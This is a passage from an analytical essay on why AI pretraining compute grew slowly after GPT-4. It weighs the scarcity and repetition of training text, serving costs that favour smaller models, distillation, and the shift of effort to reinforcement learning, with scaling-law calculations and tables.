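You's objection to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP was much weaker by the end of 2025. Such a run needs 325,000 H100s for 90 days, which would have been 84% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 but was 19% at the end of 2025. You's forecast put the first pretraining run of that size in 2027, but Nesov estimates that the models of 2026 already used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

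## The view that good text was running out

A larger run needs more text as well as more chips. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as many tokens. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so a successor scaled up a hundredfold, in line with the earlier pace, would have needed about 130 trillion. Some prominent people, including Sutskever, doubted that so much good text existed. Elon Musk claimed that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this. When GPT-4.5 came out, Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed a dwindling supply of good data among the limits on pretraining.

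In a public talk after the launch of GPT-4.5, the team that trained it said that "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The team said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that this had changed for some aspects of the data. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes them as saying that GPT models use data very well but that there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight" they can gain from it. But the team had also run short of chips, and the shortage of data did not stop them from using about ten times GPT-4's compute.

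### How much public text exists

The main estimates come from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. In an update of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The new figure comes from three steps:

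1. Google's index, which stands in for the public web, has about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each input gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. After removing duplicates, a developer can use between 10 and 40% of web text without hurting the model much. That leaves roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.
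3. A developer can train on the same text more than once, which the team counts as multiplying the stock by up to five.

The estimate rose so much because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and scientific papers, and that repeating text in training did little harm. Villalobos and colleagues now expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The stock would support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 2,000 times GPT-4's compute. Developers who overtrain their models would run out sooner.

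No single company can use all of this text. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around another quadrillion tokens, by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, but competing companies control that text, and using it would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits. OpenAI and Google were racing to secure sources of even public text, and sometimes paying for them, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024). Websites that block crawlers and publishers that demand licenses further reduce the usable stock. Losing half of 100 trillion usable tokens would still leave more than any developer has disclosed using, but the loss would do more harm if it fell mainly on the best text. Paying people to write replacements would be impractical, because ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions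 of dollars.

### What developers had and what larger runs needed

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one of the largest published figures for training set size, 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Alibaba had collected for its previous models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) show that some newer models still use far fewer tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Comment |
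|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 13 trillion | Leaked figure, including repeats |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | Includes synthetic text and text from PDFs |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | over 30 trillion | Training unfinished when announced |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | Drawn from a mix of 20 trillion |
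| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | Over 15 trillion with other tokenizers |

The last row is a reminder that token counts are not strictly comparable, because each developer's software splits text into tokens differently.

The compute formula shows how much text a larger run needs. If a model trains on k tokens per parameter, then N = D/k and C = 6D²/k, so

D = √(kC/6)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the estimated total for Grok 4, this calculation gives 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. It gives 100 trillion at 120 tokens per parameter, which is Nesov's ratio for a model with one active parameter in eight. The table repeats the calculation for training runs of other sizes and adds his ratio of 40 for dense models.

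| Training compute | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 40 | At 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-5) | 13 trillion | 18 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ (about GPT-4.5) | 26 trillion | 37 trillion | 65 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (about Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 58 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 2.1 × 10²⁷ (100 times GPT-4) | 84 trillion | 118 trillion | 205 trillion |

For 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives 23 trillion tokens, and one of the methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a similar figure, 26.5 trillion.

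At the scale of GPT-5, developers had enough text, or nearly enough, at any of these ratios. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's scaling law gave an optimum of 16.55 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. A dataset the size of Qwen3's would also have been enough for GPT-4.5 at the two lower ratios. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter, a developer with 36 trillion tokens would have to train on them almost three times, and one with 15 trillion nearly seven times. Whether text was scarce therefore depends largely on how much a model improves from training on the same text again.

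### Training on the same text more than once

Most arguments about repeated text go back to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they held compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe the results, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective number of tokens:

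D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. While R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. Each later pass adds less, and D′ never exceeds about 16 times U, no matter how large R gets. A developer who has 15 trillion tokens and needs 41 trillion would make about 2.7 passes over them and, by this formula, get the benefit of about 40 trillion new tokens.

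A 0.5% difference in loss is less trivial than it sounds, because most of the loss is irreducible. Under the corrected scaling law, training the 8.7-billion-parameter model with a sixth less compute would raise its loss by about that much. The formula from Muennighoff's team also cannot describe a loss that rises again with repetition. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the team fitted it without most of the runs in which this happened.

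Later work suggests that repeating data harms larger models more. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the scaling law that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the standard law was a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, while under theirs it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. In their test, the larger model reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 3.02 for the smaller one. This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who advised putting extra compute into more passes before a larger model.

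Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by finding how much new text would have given the same loss. In a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about five passes. When the team fixed the amount of text and made the model larger, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with a run on new text, is about

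0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte

with R again counting the passes after the first. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has 2 trillion parameters. If it reads 15 trillion tokens 2.7 times, the penalty is 0.0043 bits per byte, or about 0.012 in loss per token. That is half of what the corrected scaling law promises from increasing compute from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, however, so it could be badly wrong for one several thousand times larger.

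Better training methods reduce the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues cut theirs by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. Kim and colleagues asked how far better methods could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further. The team estimates that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods. A single small model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users don't need to run all eight. Llama 3 was trained on about 75,000 times as much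 text as this experiment used, but the team predicts from its fitted curves that the saving in text would persist at larger scales.

Other groups have found more ways to get value from repeats. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) raised R* from 4.4 to 6.9 by keeping only part of a network's connections active and changing which ones during training, a different method from mixture-of-experts. Their starting value of 4.4 is less than a third of Muennighoff's, so estimates of how fast repeats lose value vary widely. Even at 4.4, 15 trillion tokens read 2.7 times would be worth about 36 trillion new ones. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes earlier advice on the best model size and number of passes because it came from experiments that used the same training settings at every scale.

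A developer can also avoid repetition by training a larger model on the text it has. With 15 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a single pass allows a model with 5.6 trillion parameters. Under the corrected scaling law, its reducible loss is 0.049, against 0.047 for the ideal split and 0.082 for a run of GPT-4's size, so having barely a third of the ideal amount of text raises the loss only slightly. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that making models larger on a fixed stock of text can be worth up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. However, the 5.6-trillion-parameter model is almost three times as large as the ideal one, so it is more expensive to run.

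### Synthetic and rewritten text

Developers can also use models to write new training text. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages and about 800 billion of code. Qwen3's training set also includes synthetic text, along with trillions of tokens that an image-reading model extracted from PDFs. Unlike rephrased web pages, the PDFs add to the stock of human writing, because earlier training sets had mostly missed them.

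Generating the text takes much less compute than training on it. A model with GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. Generating 41 trillion tokens would therefore take 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under 5% of the compute for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The value of synthetic text is harder to estimate. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that it reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can produce less varied and less realistic text, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. A rephrased web page has new wording but few new facts, so it is probably more useful than another pass over the original but less useful than a new page. Chai and Xiong tested a much weaker way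 of varying repeated text, splitting the same words into different tokens, and found that it helped only when they repeated the text many times. Recent training sets contain trillions of synthetic tokens, which shows that developers consider them useful but not how much new human text they can replace.

### When text would limit a run

In late 2024 Nesov estimated that a shortage of text would not seriously interfere with pretraining below about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 300 times GPT-4's compute. He started from a collection of 240 trillion raw tokens and guessed that at least 50 trillion were of some use. Five passes over those make 250 trillion. At 60 tokens per parameter, his estimate for a dense model of that size, the limit is

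C = 6 × (250 trillion)² / 60 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

He thought developers could reach 5 × 10²⁸ with 15 passes and some loss of quality. He expects a real shortage with the systems of 2028 to 2030, which would need more than 1,000 trillion tokens, including repeats.

The 50 trillion figure is the weakest part of this estimate, because the limit depends on the square of the amount of text. On the same assumptions, a developer with 15 trillion good tokens could reach only 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. With Qwen3's 36 trillion, the limit is 3.2 × 10²⁷. Each of these figures is halved for a sparse model that needs 120 tokens per active parameter. Training on the text five times may also reduce performance more than Nesov assumes. For his run at the limit, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty about as large as the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute, although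 this applies the formula even further beyond the models they tested.

Nesov's figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the compute at which the supply of text starts to matter. But even with these corrections, the limit is well above the compute used to train most leading models from 2023 to 2025.

### Quantity and quality

All these calculations treat tokens as equally good. Developers use the best text first, so the text they add later is usually worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the raw web text, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating the best tenth. They estimate that a tenth of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, is about 13 trillion tokens, which is close to the amount that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used. By this strict standard, developers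 may have used most of the best web text by 2024, even though several times as much usable text remained.

Some kinds of text are scarcer than the total suggests. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed GPT-4.5's weak coding on a lack of code, which more web pages would not have fixed. Lovelace and colleagues name mathematics, code and less widely used languages as fields where there is often far less text than a developer has the compute to train on. The OpenAI team's remark about a ceiling fits this kind of shortage better than a general lack of tokens.

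### Whether text limited the size of the runs

Total parameters barely grew between GPT-4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. A shortage of text should have pushed developers toward larger models, because extra parameters are the obvious use for compute when text is fixed. The companies also didn't spend as if text were their main problem. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

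The supply of text therefore did not limit the size of most leading models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably GPT-5 used no more than about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers had enough tokens for runs of that size. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 used much more compute. A lack of text would have forced a serious compromise only in a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute, and no developer had the hardware for one yet.

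Scarce text probably did limit how much a larger run improved the model. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimates above range from almost no loss, if the developer trains a larger model, to a loss of half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, if it repeats 15 trillion tokens. Neither estimate includes the harm from adding worse text. A developer that expected such a loss would have had one more reason to use its compute elsewhere, so scarce text may have indirectly kept some runs small.

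## The view that cheap serving favored smaller models

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it for every token it produces. Larger models cost more per token, so a company with many users has a reason to keep its models small even when it has the chips and text to train a larger one. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) argued that this had already happened. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion total parameters, and if the trend since GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He called this a reduction of close to ten times, but relative to GPT-4 his figures give a reduction of nine times for GPT-4o and 4.5 times for Sonnet.

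Some of Erdil's evidence is solid because it comes from open models, whose sizes are known. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks. Erdil had to infer the sizes of closed models from their price and speed.

### Inferring size from price and speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains that all the requests in a batch share one read of the parameters. Within limits, a larger batch therefore takes no longer, and the cost per token falls in proportion to the batch size.

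At one byte per parameter, GPT-4 takes up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip reads 4.8 terabytes per second, and in a large batch some token will need almost every expert, so each step takes at least

1.8 / (16 × 4.8) ≈ 0.023 seconds

Each user can then get at most about 43 tokens per second. At Erdil's assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, with 64 requests in a batch, a million tokens cost about $5. A model an eighth the size could run eight times as fast on the same chips, at about $0.60 per million tokens. Real systems are slower because the chips also exchange data and reread each user's conversation.

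Erdil's own model, in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), also includes limits on arithmetic, network bandwidth and latency, and searches for the cheapest way to reach each speed. A provider can always make a language model faster by paying more per token, so a model's speed is more informative when the model is also cheap.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
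|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |

Erdil estimated from GPT-4o's price and speed that it was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. His figure for Sonnet is weaker, because he thought a highly optimized system might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. His lower estimate therefore depends on Anthropic earning a large margin. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei confirms only that Sonnet is "a mid-sized model".

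Prices can also exaggerate differences in size. AI Futures Project guessed that GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large as GPT-4o, although its output cost 15 times as much. It reasoned that spreading a model over more chips adds extra costs, and that OpenAI may have set a high price to discourage use. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also says that the models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, but those sizes come from Epoch AI, so this is not a separate estimate.

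A newer method estimates model size from factual knowledge instead of price. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, many very obscure, on the theory that a model must store such facts because it cannot work them out. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in total parameters added 15.9 percentage points to the score. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which implies that GPT-4 was only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o. But Li's curve puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked figure, and its 90% range is a factor of three in either direction, so the test is too imprecise to rule out Erdil's estimate. Both results could also be roughly right if GPT-4o was sparser than GPT-4, since a sparser model can store more facts for the same arithmetic per token.

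Li's results for later models are harder to reconcile with this view. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and GPT-5 about the same, which puts both near 2 trillion parameters. If so, OpenAI had returned to GPT-4's size by April 2025, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are less likely to share a base model. But GPT-4.1 sold for less than GPT-4o, so it was probably still cheap to run.

### Why models shrank

Erdil's main explanation is demand. Until early 2023, developers chose the model size that reached a given ability with the least training compute. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, far more people used the models than the companies had expected, and serving them became a large part of the total cost.

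He also cites the move from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, who pointed out that their smaller Chinchilla model needed much less compute to run. That move explains little of what happened after GPT-4, which was already trained on 46 tokens per active parameter, according to the leaked figures. Even at Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter for sparse models, GPT-4's compute would call for 175 billion active parameters instead of 280 billion, only 1.6 times fewer.

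Long reasoning is a third cause. A chatbot that writes at human reading speed is fast enough, but a model that produces ten hidden reasoning tokens for each visible one has to be much faster. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied a related case, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and succeeds if any of them is right. With a fixed budget for answering, a smaller model gets more attempts. The team fitted its scaling law to 106 models and found that the best model was far smaller, and trained on far more text, than it would be under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. However, all of the team's models had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, and many attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. Long reasoning also fits GPT-4o less well as an explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-4o four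 months before its first reasoning model.

The last cause Erdil gives is synthetic data. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, but a developer that keeps one of every 100 attempts uses 33 times as much compute to generate the text as to train on it. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute without making its model larger. The usual count of training compute excludes the compute used for generation, so it could make growth look slower than it was. Erdil said that not all labs had fully adopted the method by the end of 2024.

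### What a smaller model saves

The compute a model uses over its lifetime is approximately

6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

where S is the number of tokens it processes for users. Serving overtakes training once S is more than three times D. GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and serving 100 trillion tokens with its 280 billion active parameters would take another 5.6 × 10²⁵. The 100 trillion is an assumption, but a reasonable one. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, which at $5 per million tokens would pay for some 360 trillion, and the real cost per token was probably several times higher.

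A model with a quarter of the active parameters would cut the serving compute to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would have to train on more text to be as good. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much more by holding the loss fixed in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. With the paper's constants, GPT-4's figures give a reducible loss of 0.138, of which 0.058 comes from limited size and 0.080 from limited text. At 70 billion parameters the size part rises to 0.092, so the text part has to fall to 0.046, which takes 95 trillion tokens.

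The table repeats this for other sizes, with compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column assumes that a FLOP costs ten times as much in serving as in training.

| Active parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Training | Serving 100 trillion tokens | Total | Total weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 58 |
| 140 billion | 27 trillion | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 30 |
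| 70 billion | 95 trillion | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 18 |
| 35 billion | 1,400 trillion | 29 | 0.7 | 30 | 36 |

Halving the model's size saves about a third of the total compute with almost no extra training. At a quarter of the size, the total is slightly higher than at half, and at an eighth, the extra training uses far more compute than the company saves on serving.

The weighted column matters because chips do much less useful arithmetic while generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 1% of their peak speed when generating text and 50% in training. In one example, a developer expects to serve 10 trillion tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters. Switching to the size that minimizes total FLOP saves 12% of the compute, while switching to 21.5 billion parameters, the size that minimizes cost, saves 54% of the money. Large providers run bigger batches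 and do better than 1%, so the table uses a smaller penalty.

These token counts depend heavily on the constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the 140-billion-parameter model needs 56 trillion tokens, and the saving in total FLOP shrinks to 4%, although the weighted cost still falls by 44%. The 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 25,000 trillion tokens, which is infeasible. Both sets of constants come from dense models, so applying them to GPT-4's active parameters gives only a rough estimate.

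Sardana and colleagues tested such long training with 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a curve fitted to ordinary runs predicted, so the larger token counts in the table are probably too low.

More text alone therefore cannot explain how a model a quarter or an eighth of GPT-4's size outperformed it. Llama 3.3 outperformed GPT-4 with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, less than a sixth of the tokens required under the more generous constants. Benchmark scores are not the same as loss, and post-training accounts for part of the difference. Better data and training methods must explain much of the rest, perhaps with help from larger models.

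### Distillation

In ordinary pretraining, a model given "I really like" learns only that "chocolate" came next. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller model, the student, learns to match those probabilities. The student therefore also learns that "coffee" was likely and "gravel" was not. In a simpler version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote.

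Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the method's inventors, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that it began as a way to compress an ensemble of about 50 image models into one that Google could afford to run. He said that the teacher's probabilities make it useful to go over the same data many times, which would also help a developer short of text. He also said that for several generations, Google's small Flash model has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model.

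Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of distillation, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse. Ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough text and compute, and the compute needed rises with the student's size.

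Their other main result concerns what to count. The full cost of a student is approximately

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The middle term is the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student and counts all three terms, it always does better to train the student directly. Distillation pays when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a whole family of models.

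Suppose a teacher of GPT-4's size trains a student with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, computing the teacher's probabilities takes 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the teacher's pretraining took 2.2 × 10²⁵. The total is about seven times what a table of training compute would normally show for the student.

Training a large unreleased teacher takes a large pretraining run, so any account of how big the runs became should include it. But adding that run's compute to every student's total would count it several times. Dean said that Google has internal models "not necessarily meant to be released or served", so lists of released models may well miss some large runs.

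There is little sign that unreleased teacher models were large enough to change the conclusion that pretraining runs grew little in 2024. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Amodei denies this for Sonnet, saying that its training involved no larger or more expensive model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, the rumor was that Anthropic had used text from the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, around the time OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5, so its teacher, if it had one, could have been GPT-4. Busbridge and colleagues also found that when they count all of the teacher's compute, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, which gives developers little reason to build an enormous teacher just for small students.

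### Small models and flat training compute

Cheap serving is a good reason to build small models, but a developer that halves its model's size can double the training text and use just as much training compute. Meta kept the same size, 70 billion parameters, for the largest Llama 2 model and its Llama 3 counterpart but raised the training text from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose almost tenfold. It also estimates that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same as GPT-4, with less than half the active parameters. Across open models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by 2025 recent models used about 20 times Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio.

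Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on smarter models because these are so valuable. On that view, savings from cheaper serving should also have led to larger training runs.

The preference for small models can hold down compute only in combination with something else, and scarce text is the obvious candidate. If GPT-4o had an eighth of GPT-4's active parameters, or 35 billion, then 100 trillion training tokens would bring it only to GPT-4's compute:

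6 × 35 billion × 100 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o would require 180 trillion training tokens, five times the 36 trillion in Qwen3's training set. So either GPT-4o had more active parameters than this calculation assumes, or its training compute was lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

Returns also diminish faster when a developer adds training text without enlarging the model. Under the corrected scaling law, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 150 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion removes 16% of its reducible loss. Splitting the same tenfold increase in compute between model size and text removes 34%. A company that had fixed its model's size to limit serving costs would get about half the usual benefit from a larger run.

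Even so, the demand for cheap serving does not fully explain the pause. Developers could have kept GPT-4's 280 billion active parameters and still used eight times its compute by training on 100 trillion tokens, but most leading models used less than three times its compute. Developers could also have sold a large model at a high price alongside a small one. Dean says Google wants both, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, but only for a few months.

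### Whether the pressure lasted

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He reasoned that better chips make larger models affordable, and that larger models gain more from a big reasoning budget. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* adds that a larger model may need fewer reasoning tokens. A model that costs four times as much per token but solves a problem with a fifth of the tokens is cheaper overall. What customers will pay still limits model size. Erdil estimated that a model 50 times GPT-4's size would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and produce only 10 to 20 tokens per second.

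In June 2026, demand for tokens was still growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google released these four small models that year while repeatedly delaying its flagship. Yet Li's test puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion. If high demand alone had kept models small in 2024, it should have done so again in 2026. Erdil's point about better chips may explain the difference, since they lower the cost of serving a model of any given size.

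## The view that reinforcement learning was the better use of compute

Developers already had a reason to keep models small, because small models were cheaper to serve, and from late 2024 reinforcement learning (RL) let them make those models much better. On this view, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because an extra dollar improved a model more when spent on RL than on pretraining. Ord gives a similar history in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In his account, developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and turned to training existing base models further with RL.

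### Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5

Epoch AI set out the argument in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release. It starts from the old ratio of about 100 to 1 between pretraining and post-training compute. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At the old ratio, tripling post-training compute adds about 2% to the cost of a run, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples the cost.

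Epoch AI also estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning methods, it could match that performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI then added more post-training and overtook GPT-4.5 while still spending less.

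The dollar amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI's own estimates of GPT-4.5's cluster and schedule imply a cost of about $370 million at $2 per chip-hour. The tenfold saving matters more. It comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times the pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MATH and Mock AIME, two sets of competition mathematics. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure from limited data that varies with the benchmark. All three tests have answers that a computer can check, which makes them unusually well suited to RL, so the saving is probably smaller for tasks such as writing. The comparison also leaves out the extra compute o1 uses to produce longer answers. Epoch AI attributes only about half of the improvement to the training.

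### Why OpenAI did not simply post-train GPT-4.5

If RL improves any base model, OpenAI could have applied it to GPT-4.5 and benefited from both RL and the larger pretraining run. Epoch AI answers that testing the new methods on so large a model would have taken too much time or compute, because the model has to generate a great many attempts. If GPT-4.5 was five times as large as GPT-4o, as AI Futures Project guessed, each tuning experiment would have taken about five times as much compute. OpenAI would also have needed more good training problems, which take time to design and collect. It was already under pressure to release something, since many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

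Epoch AI gives less weight to serving costs because OpenAI could have post-trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. But time pressure would explain a delay of only months, and GPT-5.1, released three months after GPT-5, probably used the same small base model. The cost of serving a large model may therefore have mattered more than Epoch AI suggests.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

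In documents shown to investors in September 2024, OpenAI put that year's spending on training compute at $3 billion, according to Epoch AI. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes the cost was spread over two years, so it counts $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total for research and development. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion. The projection for 2025 was about $9 billion.

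Final runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion, and RL took a tiny part of that. Epoch AI estimates that RL for the early reasoning models used 1 to 30% of the base model's compute, which is between 3.8 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model built on GPT-4o. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, this much compute costs between $0.5 million and $16 million. The real cost may have been several times higher, because chips do less useful arithmetic while generating attempts, but it would still have been a small share of the budget. By the same calculation, all of GPT-5's final training cost about $70 million, less than 1% of the 2025 projection. Another run of GPT-4.5's size would have cost about 4% of that projection.

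The final RL runs did not use up the compute needed for a larger pretraining run, but RL could have competed with pretraining for researchers' time and for experimental compute, which was most of the budget. Raschka describes pretraining in this period as still improving but "boring", with most of the attention on RL. That is more consistent with a company's best researchers having moved to RL than with the company having run out of money for pretraining.

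### What reinforcement learning achieved

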